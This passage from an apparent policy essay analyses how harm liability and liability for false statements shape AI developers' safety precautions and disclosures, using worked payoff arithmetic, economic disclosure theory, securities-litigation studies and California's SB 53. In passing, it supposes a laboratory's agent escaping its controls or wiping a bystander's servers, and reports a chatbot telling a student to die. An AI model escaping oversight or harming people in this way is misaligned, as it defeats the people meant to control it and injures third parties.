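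The evidence that liability prevents accidents is weaker for consumer products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found little sign that lawsuits had reduced accidents, and argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already push makers of popular products to make them safe. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied a law that ended manufacturers' liability for a small aircraft once it was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

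These findings apply less well to the server owner. A pilot can inspect his plane, but a bystander can do little about a laboratory's agent and can't punish the laboratory by taking her business elsewhere. Liability therefore matters more in such cases, though no study has yet measured whether it makes AI developers safer.

### Internal warnings as evidence

Internal warnings can help a company prevent an accident, but they can also help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw one. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it knew the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An engineer at an AI laboratory who writes that someone will get hurt if a desk is left unstaffed creates the same kind of evidence, so a lawyer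 may suggest that she raise such concerns by phone instead.

Computer security provides direct evidence of this. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, because they feared a plaintiff would obtain the documents. The next attack on the same company could then exploit a weakness that nobody had recorded.

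Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to write something down. The EU directive has a similar gap, because a company can disclose only documents that exist. Haykel discusses offering immunity to developers that accept outside audits and disclose more, but this would leave victims to bear their own losses. In 2005, Congress chose a narrower solution for hospitals, making the safety analyses they prepare for approved patient safety organizations privileged while keeping patients' medical records available to the courts. An equivalent rule for AI could protect the engineer's analysis of the empty desk and still let the server owner obtain the roster and the logs.

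## Working out what each rule makes a company do

An AI developer that fears a lawsuit can make its systems safer, but it can also change its wording, keep fewer records or say nothing. Simple arithmetic shows when making them safer is the cheapest choice. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real developer's costs. The calculation assumes the company knows the odds and cares only about money.

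### A $40 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and lowers the annual chance that the developer's system does $2 billion of damage to other people from 3% to 0.5%. Expected damage falls from $60 million to $10 million, so society saves $50 million by spending $40 million.

A developer that always had to pay for the damage in full would install the safeguard, because it would expect to lose $60 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, including the purchase price.

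If the victims can prove what caused the damage only half the time, the developer expects to pay $30 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The safeguard would save the developer $25 million but cost $40 million, so the developer doesn't adopt it. The result is the same if victims can always prove their case but the developer has only $1 billion to pay them. If both problems apply, the saving falls to $12.5 million.

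The general version of this calculation comes from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). A company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. The illustration uses q for the chance that the victim sues and wins. Whenever q is below one or the company owns less than the harm it might do, it spends too little on care.

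Requiring every developer to install the safeguard would be wasteful in some cases. If a developer's system could do at most $1 billion of damage, the safeguard would prevent only $25 million of expected harm but cost $40 million. The developer may know the limit of the damage when the regulator does not. Shavell therefore finds that a mixture of regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would if there were no lawsuits, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more. But if companies would hardly ever pay for the harm they do, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone.

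*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they cause, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers of advanced AI know much more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns, which favors regulation.

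### Adding a claim about the safeguard

The developer can also tell customers that it has the safeguard. Suppose a precise claim, such as "an automatic monitor covers every test run", brings in $20 million of extra sales. Customers can't check the claim, so a lie brings in just as much. An investigator can prove the lie half the time, and the developer then pays a fine, F. A vague claim, such as "we maintain strong safeguards", brings in no extra sales. If there is no safeguard, an investigator can prove the vague claim false 5% of the time.

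Leaving harm liability out for the moment, the developer has four choices.

| Choice | Payoff in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Install the safeguard and say so | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Skip it and claim precisely to have it | 20 − 0.5F |
| Skip it and make a vague claim | −0.05F |
| Skip it and say nothing | 0 |

Suppose a law makes the developer publish something about its safeguards but lets it choose the words, so it can't stay silent. The developer does better by lying than by being vague as long as 20 − 0.5F is greater than −0.05F, which is true for fines below about $44 million. Above that, it chooses to be vague. Vagueness costs it only five cents for each dollar of the fine, so it prefers this to the safeguard until the fine reaches $400 million. Raising the fine between $44 million and $400 million therefore doesn't improve safety.

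If the law also requires a precise answer, the developer can no longer be vague. Installing the safeguard is better for the developer than lying once the fine exceeds $80 million, a fifth of the fine needed under the looser law.

Both results leave out the possibility that the developer admits it has no safeguard. If the admission would cost it less than $20 million in lost business, admitting is cheaper than adding the safeguard, however large the fine for lying. So a duty to answer precisely makes systems safer only if customers, insurers or regulators act on such an admission. Even if they don't, the public would still learn which developers lack the safeguard.

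If staying silent costs the developer nothing, it lies when the fine is below $40 million and says nothing when the fine is higher. It never installs the safeguard, because that would lose $20 million whatever the fine. With a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, lying is still worth $19.5 million to the developer.

### Why the two rules work better together

With the imperfect harm liability back in place, the safeguard saves the developer $25 million in damages. Compared with saying nothing and having no safeguard, installing it and saying so is worth 20 − 40 + 25, or $5 million. The lie is still worth 20 − 0.5F, which is less than $5 million once the fine exceeds $30 million. With a fine that large, the two rules together are enough to get the safeguard installed even when the developer can stay silent without penalty, whereas neither was enough alone.

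Under harm liability alone, the safeguard costs the developer $15 million more than it saves in liability. The extra sales from claiming to have the safeguard cover that gap, but a developer that can lie without penalty gets those sales without buying it. With a fine for false statements, the developer profits from the claim only if it has the safeguard.

This depends heavily on the $20 million of extra sales, as the next table shows for a developer that is free to stay silent.

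| Extra sales from the precise claim | Statement liability alone | Both kinds of liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Lies if the fine is below $20 million, otherwise stays silent | The same |
| $20 million | Lies if the fine is below $40 million, otherwise stays silent | Lies if the fine is below $30 million, otherwise installs the safeguard |
| $45 million | Lies if the fine is below $80 million, otherwise installs the safeguard | Lies if the fine is below $30 million, otherwise installs the safeguard |

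If customers care little about safety, even the combination fails. If they care enough to pay more than the safeguard costs, statement liability alone can be enough. A bank buying an agent to handle its accounts might well pay for reliable evidence of monitoring. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework probably wouldn't, and a stranger whose servers the agent might wipe isn't a customer.

### When silence is bad news

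The illustration gives silence a payoff of zero, which assumes that customers conclude nothing from it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a well-known argument that they should assume the worst. In its example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He may say as little as he likes about how many are in it, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number.

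Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can be vague but cannot make false statements. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman tells him everything that matters.

Economists call this process unraveling. If unraveling worked for AI, a ban on false statements would be enough to make developers disclose what they know. A developer that lost more than $20 million of business by staying silent would also choose to install the safeguard and say so, provided the fine for lying exceeded $80 million.

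Unraveling depends on conditions that AI safety claims often don't meet. One is that buyers can easily check the claim afterwards, as they can check a stated number of apples by counting them. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no clear meaning. Nobody can verify "our model is safe" either, because "safe" has no clear meaning.

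Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Silence about a test strongly suggests a bad result if buyers know the developer ran it, but a developer that never ran the test has no result to hide.

Even a developer that publishes a lot can mislead by selection. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and finds that the salesman will report the most favorable ones. If a developer runs forty tests and its readers will read only ten results, it will show them the ten best. A careful reader would assume that the other thirty went no better than the worst of those ten, but wouldn't know how much worse.

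Developers may have other reasons for silence. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals the laboratory's progress to a competitor, which may then speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a laboratory is quiet because it is careless or because it is ahead. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers, evaluators and governments may also suppress information about a risk if they have no legal protection when they disclose it before there is a fix.

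Experience with ordinary products also suggests that unraveling is incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) summarizes research showing that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them and makers of less healthy food often did not. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled food, they should have made little change in response to the new labels.

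Grossman also suggests a remedy for claims that nobody can check. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car is built, but she can tell when it breaks down, so a guarantee against breakdowns can replace a promise about quality. Harm liability works similarly for a model whose safety is hard to describe. One advantage over a guarantee is that it can cover people who never bought anything from the developer.

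### When lying is costly but possible

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can't lie, but in practice a developer can lie and risk a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) studies a speaker who faces a larger penalty the further a claim is from the truth, and whose audience knows this.

Suppose safety had a score from 0 to 100. A developer at 60 might claim 70, and readers who expect this would subtract ten and arrive at the true score. But an honest developer that reported 60 would suffer, because readers would take its score to be 50. Near the top of the scale, developers run out of room to exaggerate. Those at 90, 95 and 99 might all claim 100, and readers could not tell them apart. Higher penalties reduce the exaggeration and shrink the group at the top, but no finite penalty eliminates either.

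Kartik then lets the speaker be vague. A developer whose true score is 60 could truthfully say that its score is "between 40 and 90" without risking any penalty, but it would gain nothing, because readers would respond as if it had claimed exactly 40. In the illustration, by contrast, a vague claim let a developer avoid the penalty at little loss. The results differ only because the customers in the illustration treat a vague claim like silence and are indifferent to both.

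Kartik's model also allows an outcome where everyone stays silent and readers ignore anything that is said. He sets this outcome aside because standard methods of ruling out implausible beliefs eliminate it. It might be harder to dismiss in AI safety, where many readers have no idea what a good answer would look like.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how a duty to disclose can encourage companies not to test, since a company that runs no test has no bad result to disclose. In an invented example, a test is equally likely to show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The developer's business is worth $100 million if customers know the model is safe and $40 million if they know it is dangerous.

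Suppose the law requires developers to disclose any test results they have. Customers then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and they treat its model as average, which makes its business worth $65 million. If the developer tests, its business has an even chance of being worth $100 million or $40 million. The average is $70 million, so the test is worth only $5 million to the developer.

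Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and about half of developers test. Some silent developers have bad results, so customers are more suspicious of all of them, and a silent developer's business is worth perhaps $55 million. A developer that tests gets $100 million if the result is good and can stay silent and get $55 million if it is bad, which averages $77.5 million. That is $22.5 million more than it would get without testing, so it would run a $10 million test under this rule but not under the mandatory one.

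Polinsky and Shavell say that companies hiding this way ride "on the coattails" of companies that don't know their own risks. This hiding also explains why unraveling stops partway. Silent companies that never tested would like to prove it, but a private auditor can't easily confirm that a company lacks information. The government might be able to, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. A duty to disclose depends on that power.

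Mandatory disclosure can still be the better rule, because it gives customers the bad results as well as the good ones. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can leave society better off. Mandatory disclosure would also no longer discourage testing if regulators could require the right tests, but they seldom know enough to do this well. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of AI tests could go out of date much faster than a bicycle standard.

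Harm liability changes the result only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, companies in this model take reasonable care and so never pay, which leaves customers as worried about the risk as before. Under strict liability, customers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the test result, so a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. The company still wants to know the risk because it will pay for the harm, and it may disclose bad results voluntarily if that helps customers avoid accidents.

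That conclusion may not hold for catastrophic risks, because it assumes full compensation. A customer who doubts that the developer could pay would still want to see the test result, and the developer would again have a reason not to run the test.

### Precautions that look good in court

Harm liability can also lead companies to choose less effective precautions. Schlanger (2006), in *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence*, argues that potential defendants prefer precautions they can easily prove they took. A doctor worried about malpractice might order an electrocardiogram, which leaves a record, when a longer examination would have told her more. Similarly, an AI developer might choose an automated monitor that produces a log over better training for the engineers who read it. This is often harmless, and the monitor may be the better precaution.

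Liability for harm creates more troubling incentives. Schlanger expects defendants to avoid telling victims where an injury came from, and to prefer types of harm that are hard to trace. They may also move risky work into a thinly funded company, or avoid supervising a contractor because doing so could make them liable for the contractor's mistakes.

In the illustration, poor records can undo the advantage of combining the two rules. Suppose keeping no logs cut the chance of proving causation from one half to one quarter. Without the safeguard, the developer's expected damages would fall from $30 million to $15 million. Installing and advertising the safeguard was worth only $5 million. The developer would therefore do better to skip both the safeguard and the logs, unless going without logs cost more than $10 million. The missing logs would also make it harder to prove that a statement about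 monitoring was false.

Engineers need logs to fix faults, so going without them can easily cost that much. A developer is more likely to keep the logs but avoid writing down what they mean. Lawyers already discourage written reports after cyberattacks, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is no reason to think AI will be different.

### Predicted behavior under each rule

These predictions assume that no separate law requires testing or record-keeping.

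| Behavior | Statement liability alone | Harm liability alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking care | Only if a true claim earns more than the safeguard costs, or a bad answer would be expensive | Yes, if the company expects victims to win and to collect enough | More likely, because sales and avoided damages both help pay for the safeguard |
| Candor | Fewer lies, but no reward for admitting a weakness | Discouraged where admissions help plaintiffs; encouraged where warnings prevent accidents the company would pay for | Companies with good safeguards describe them precisely; others still avoid admissions |
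| Vagueness | Attractive when the company must say something and readers don't punish vagueness | Somewhat attractive, since precise warnings can show that the company foresaw the harm | Less attractive to a company that has the safeguard and can profit from saying so |
| Silence | Attractive whenever it is legal and customers ignore it | Attractive if disclosure would help victims trace the harm | Still attractive to a company without the safeguard |
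| Not testing | Encouraged if the company must disclose the results | Encouraged under negligence if results become evidence; discouraged under strict liability if the company can pay | Depends on whether the value of knowing the risk exceeds the cost of disclosing it |
| Not recording | Encouraged, because logs can prove a claim false | Encouraged, because logs can prove causation and carelessness | Strongly encouraged, because one log can support both claims |
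| Contesting causation | Mainly in investors' suits, over what moved the share price | Strongly encouraged | Strongly encouraged for the harm claim, but no help against a fine for the statement |

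## Evidence on whether liability makes disclosures vaguer

If the arithmetic for the $40 million safeguard is right, many developers would respond to heavy fines for false statements by making vague ones. Lawsuits over AI safety claims are too new to test this. But for decades investors have sued ordinary American companies over their statements, and researchers have studied how those companies changed what they wrote.

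Most studies look at either forecasts or warnings. A forecast, such as next quarter's expected profit, is usually voluntary and gives investors something to sue over if it proves wrong. A warning about what could go wrong helps the company defend itself. Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to publish such warnings, called risk factors, in their annual reports on Form 10-K. There is little reason to expect the fear of lawsuits to affect forecasts and warnings in the same way.

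### Forecasts after a lawsuit

*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) provides the most direct support for the prediction. It examines companies in 827 class actions that investors filed over disclosures between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold conference calls about them. The forecasts they did issue covered nearer periods, were less likely to include numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. A company that used to forecast earnings of $1.00 to $1.05 a share might now forecast $0.90 to $1.15, which is much less likely to be wrong. An AI developer could similarly replace "our monitor caught 97% of attempts" with "our monitor caught the great majority".

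Actual earnings surprised investors more, which suggests that they knew less as a result. Rogers and Van Buskirk found that the forecasts were about as accurate as before the period covered by the suit. This makes it less likely that the companies changed their disclosures because they were in trouble and could no longer predict their own results. The researchers also found that the changes remained after allowing for new chief executives and wider economic trends.

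The study is still better evidence about companies that investors have already sued than about companies that merely fear a suit. A company with a case pending may disclose less because its lawyers insist on it. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, found the decline convincing but questioned what can be inferred from it about the link between disclosure and the risk of a suit.

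### When the law changes the risk of a suit

A legal change that affects only some companies provides a better test. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit began to require investors to show "deliberate" recklessness, while other circuits still accepted ordinary recklessness. The number of class actions then fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere. Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei compared 467 companies in the circuit's nine states with 467 similar companies in other states, over the four years before the ruling and the four years after.

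The western companies said less after the ruling, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), whereas they should have said more if the fear of lawsuits silences companies. They became about 6% less likely than the others to issue any earnings forecast in a given year. The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years after it the western companies averaged 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

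The likely reason is that delaying bad news can increase the damages a company owes in a class action. Suppose a company learns at the start of January that its profits will disappoint, and investors buy a million shares a month at a price that is $10 too high. If the company reveals the problem at the start of April, buyers may claim $30 million. If it does so at the start of February, they can claim at most $10 million. Forecasting bad news therefore limits potential damages, and companies have less reason to do it when investors are less able to sue.

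In *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (2018), Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found the opposite for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. At different times, many states adopted "universal demand" laws, which require the shareholder to first ask the board itself to sue. The researchers report that companies disclosed more once these laws had made derivative suits harder to bring. The companies issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results. The increase came from companies that had been more exposed to such suits and whose operations were more uncertain.

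| Event | Risk of a suit | What the companies did next |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sued the company (1996 to 2005) | Already realized | Issued fewer and vaguer forecasts |
| Ninth Circuit ruling (1999) | Fell | Issued fewer forecasts |
| Change in Nevada corporate law (2001) | Fell | Became less likely to issue forecasts |
| The Supreme Court's *Tellabs* decision set a common standard (2007) | Rose in the Ninth Circuit | Became more likely to issue forecasts there |
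| The Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision ended US suits over shares bought on foreign exchanges (2010) | Fell | Issued fewer forecasts, especially if more of their shares traded abroad |
| Universal demand laws | Fell for derivative suits | Issued more forecasts |

These findings conflict, and differences between the lawsuits may explain only part of the conflict. A class action can punish a company for revealing bad news late, whereas a derivative suit is usually about how the directors ran the company, so a candid disclosure may mainly give evidence to the shareholder who sues. But universal demand laws also made it harder to hold directors accountable in general, which could have changed their behavior in other ways.

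A more important limitation for the prediction about vagueness is that the results from the legal changes cover only how much companies said. Only the study of companies that investors had sued reports how precise the forecasts were. So the work by Houston and colleagues is good evidence that liability need not silence companies, but it doesn't show that their disclosures stay precise.

It may also be overly optimistic as a guide to AI safety. A company that hides poor profits will have to report them within months, so it gains little by waiting. A laboratory that has nobody monitoring its agents at weekends may never have to reveal that if no agent escapes, so it has much less reason to volunteer the information.

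### Less optimistic or less precise

Lawsuits may also discourage exaggeration, which is easy to confuse with vagueness. In *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011) studied whether optimistic language attracts lawsuits. According to CFO's *Upbeat words in earnings statements can get you sued, research shows* (2012), they compared 165 companies that investors had accused of fraud with 165 similar companies that had suffered comparable declines but had not been sued. They used three word lists to count optimistic and pessimistic terms in earnings announcements, the documents that investors' complaints cited most consistently.

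*Use of optimistic language in public disclosure statements* (The D&O Diary, 2012) reports that companies sued by investors had used substantially more optimistic language than companies that weren't sued. Share sales by insiders were associated with a higher risk of a suit only when the company's language was also optimistic. The study doesn't show that optimistic words caused the suits, since some of the companies may really have misled investors. It also provides no evidence on whether companies toned down their language in response to lawsuits.

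Tama-Sweet (2009) found some evidence that managers tended to sound more optimistic before they exercised their stock options, except when the threat of litigation was high. The effect of litigation appeared only after Sarbanes-Oxley. This looks more like successful deterrence than a loss of information, since a less optimistic statement can be more precise. For example, "Sales rose 2%" is less cheerful than "we are very pleased with our strong results", but it tells investors more about sales.

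Some companies change the timing of bad news instead of its wording. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, examined more than 1,600 companies that corrected their accounts between 2003 and 2009. Some managers released the correction together with other news, particularly after the *Dura* decision of 2005. Combining the news makes it harder for investors to prove what caused their loss.

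### Warnings before and after they became compulsory

Companies that feared lawsuits wrote better warnings than other companies while warnings were still voluntary. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts gave companies that expected a suit a good reason to write warnings. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared the annual reports of 181 companies at high risk of a class action with those of 112 at low risk from 1996 to 2010.

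The median high-risk company published 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words until the SEC made risk factors compulsory in 2005. It then jumped, but typically stayed below half the high-risk figure. While the warnings were voluntary, the high-risk companies also copied less from the previous year's warnings and wrote more readably, and investors could learn more from their warnings about how volatile the shares would be. These differences in quality largely disappeared after 2005, mostly because the low-risk companies improved.

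This is evidence against the simple view that fear of lawsuits makes companies vague. But the 1995 act gave companies legal protection for good warnings, which an ordinary fine for false statements does not. The comparison is also imperfect because the high-risk companies were larger and growing faster. When a particular company's risk of a suit rose, its warnings got longer, but Nelson and Pritchard found no sign that the warnings became clearer or less repetitive.

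Judges may also reward long, generic warnings. According to the congressional report on the 1995 act, "boilerplate warnings will not suffice", where boilerplate means standard text that could apply to almost any company. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough to protect its forecasts. The judges were less likely to find longer and less specific warnings inadequate. One judge noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings partly because they were almost identical to text that the Ninth Circuit had already approved.

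This makes sense because a general warning covers more outcomes. For example, "We may be unable to control our agents" covers any escape, including those that "an agent may escape through its web browser" would leave out. The study also examined letters in which SEC staff criticized companies' risk factors. Across 33,725 annual observations of companies, those whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were less likely to receive such a letter. In 57 of a sample of 200 letters, staff asked the company to add a risk factor, and in only 7 did they ask it to remove one.

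These are correlations, and the companies in the 144 lawsuits are not typical. Still, this is the most worrying result for anyone drafting an AI law, because companies that ignored official guidance to give specific warnings seem to have done better in court and with the regulator.

Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) suggest in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the compulsory warnings had the useful side effect of giving companies legal cover for their forecasts. Companies that had published no risk factors before 2005 issued more forward-looking statements afterwards, according to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work. Requiring companies to publish one kind of statement may therefore make them more willing to volunteer another.

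### How researchers measure vagueness

Researchers use programs to count features of the text in annual reports because there are tens of thousands of reports, too many to read closely. To detect copying, Nelson and Pritchard split each company's warnings into every sequence of three adjacent words. They then divided the number of sequences that two years' texts shared by the number that appeared in either. Identical texts score 1, and texts from two different companies scored about 0.02. The median was about 0.77 for low-risk companies and 0.61 for high-risk ones, so even the high-risk companies reused most of their text.

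This measure can miss the change that matters most. If the laboratory corrected "a person watches every test run" to "a person watches every weekday test run", a document of 6,000 words would still score above 0.99. For readability, Nelson and Pritchard used the Fog index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average number of words per sentence and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. "Safety comes first" scores 1.2, which means it is very easy to read, but no evidence could refute it.

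Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, come closer to measuring vagueness. Their program counts the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the count by the total number of words. To check the measure, they asked accounting students to rate how specific a sample of warnings was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the program's scores, so the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

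The invented sentences below show why a specific statement is not always a falsifiable one.

| Sentence | Details the program would count | Could evidence show it to be false? |
|---|---|---|
| "A person watches every test run." | None in 6 words | Yes, a single unwatched run |
| "Nobody watched 14 test runs in March 2026." | 1 in 8 words (the date, but not the 14) | Yes, the roster or the logs |
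| "In March 2026, Acme Labs of San Francisco took safety very seriously." | 3 in 12 words | Hardly |

Hope and colleagues applied the measure to annual reports from 2006 to 2011. When a company's warnings were more specific, its share price moved more in the days around the filing, up or down, which suggests that investors learned something. Analysts at Morgan Stanley judged risk reliably only for companies with more specific warnings. Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, also found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them. The common complaint that risk factors are worthless boilerplate is therefore too strong.

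Companies also have reasons other than lawsuits to be vague. Hope and colleagues found less specific warnings at companies that spent heavily on research, which have more secrets to keep from competitors. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes experiments in which specific detail about a risk's consequences made people less willing to invest, while specific detail about its causes made them more willing. An AI developer has plenty of secrets and would have to describe alarming consequences, so its disclosures might well be vague even if nobody could sue.

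Vagueness can occasionally lead to a lawsuit. In 2015 investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its warning about competition did not name Overstock, a rival.

### Silence about environmental performance

In June 2024 Canada began to require companies to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, responded by deleting almost everything on its website and blamed uncertainty about the new rules.

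This company group chose silence, but that is a single case. Environmental campaigners had already complained that the group's advertising was misleading, so the public may have lost some false claims along with the true ones. Companies also keep quiet without the threat of such penalties. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on annual reports, which found that companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened.

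### AI risks in annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many were adding a standard warning.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology companies. They found broad boilerplate in every group. Meta, for example, told investors there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". The large technology companies often attributed risks to misuse by others and rarely to their own systems. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not measure boilerplate systematically,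 so their study can't show whether it is becoming more common.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) checked the warnings in company filings against what went wrong. Two AI models sorted incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk. The researchers could then compare 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after.

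In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no such risk in its filings before or after.

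The companies had warned of the right type of risk both before and after 845 of the incidents. In 88% of those cases, they afterwards left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk. They described the incident, or named the product, technology or harm involved, in only about 4% of cases. Many of the original warnings were also very general. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches, almost half of the valid ones were based on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

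The study doesn't show that fear of lawsuits caused this, because it has no comparison group of companies that were free from liability. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, which probably explains the silence about harm to society better than legal caution does. A company can also be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has led to an incident, as Alphabet was over Google+.

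The figures are also limited because the incidents come largely from press reports, which miss many events and overrepresent large companies. The study leaves out companies that were not listed at the time, including OpenAI. But disclosure is becoming more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

More disclosure is not necessarily more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about computer security used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to publish such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. AI warnings could easily become less informative for the same reason. Requiring companies to report numbers may work better. Allmendinger and colleagues also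 cite a finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### What lawyers tell AI companies

Legal advice shows how liability can make a company's language vaguer. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Cooley law firm partners Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) advise companies to search their statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They call "plain, nontechnical language" the safer course for public statements and note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery.

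Their main example is the investors' suit over General Motors' Cruise robotaxis. Cruise had described its cars as both "fully driverless" and having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let the investors sue over "Level 4" because an engineering standard defines it. The judge dismissed the claim over "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Of the two terms, only the technical one, which was more informative, exposed the company to liability.

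A developer that followed only this part of the advice would say less. But Pao and colleagues also tell companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, and to use each term consistently in everything they publish or send to regulators. A rule against false statements should encourage both practices. Cooley's earlier *Academic Research Shows that Excessive Optimism Can Backfire* gave similarly mixed advice, passing on the researchers' suggestion that managers limit positive language and their recommendation to be truthful.

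If the laboratory's lawyers searched its website for "every", they would find "a person watches every test run" and learn from the roster that nobody works weekends. The laboratory might then have someone work weekends, but it could also satisfy the lawyers by making the sentence vague.

A vague public statement protects a laboratory less if the laboratory must also give a regulator a precise account of its monitoring. In the Cruise case, the judge compared the company's public account of a crash with what it had to report to regulators. Cruise had suggested that the car stopped on impact, but it had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The difference between the two accounts helped the investors show that the public one was misleading and that the company knew it.

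## Laws that forbid false statements about AI safety

Securities fraud law and the False Claims Act cover a false claim about AI safety only if it affects investors or government payments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has directly forbidden materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

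The law covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Three duties in SB 53

The text from the California Legislature contains three duties that are easy to run together.

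| Duty | Who has it | Does the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Large developers for the framework; all frontier developers for the report, though only large ones must summarize their risk assessments | No |
| Comply with the framework | Large developers | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk and how they manage it; large ones also on whether they follow their framework | Yes |

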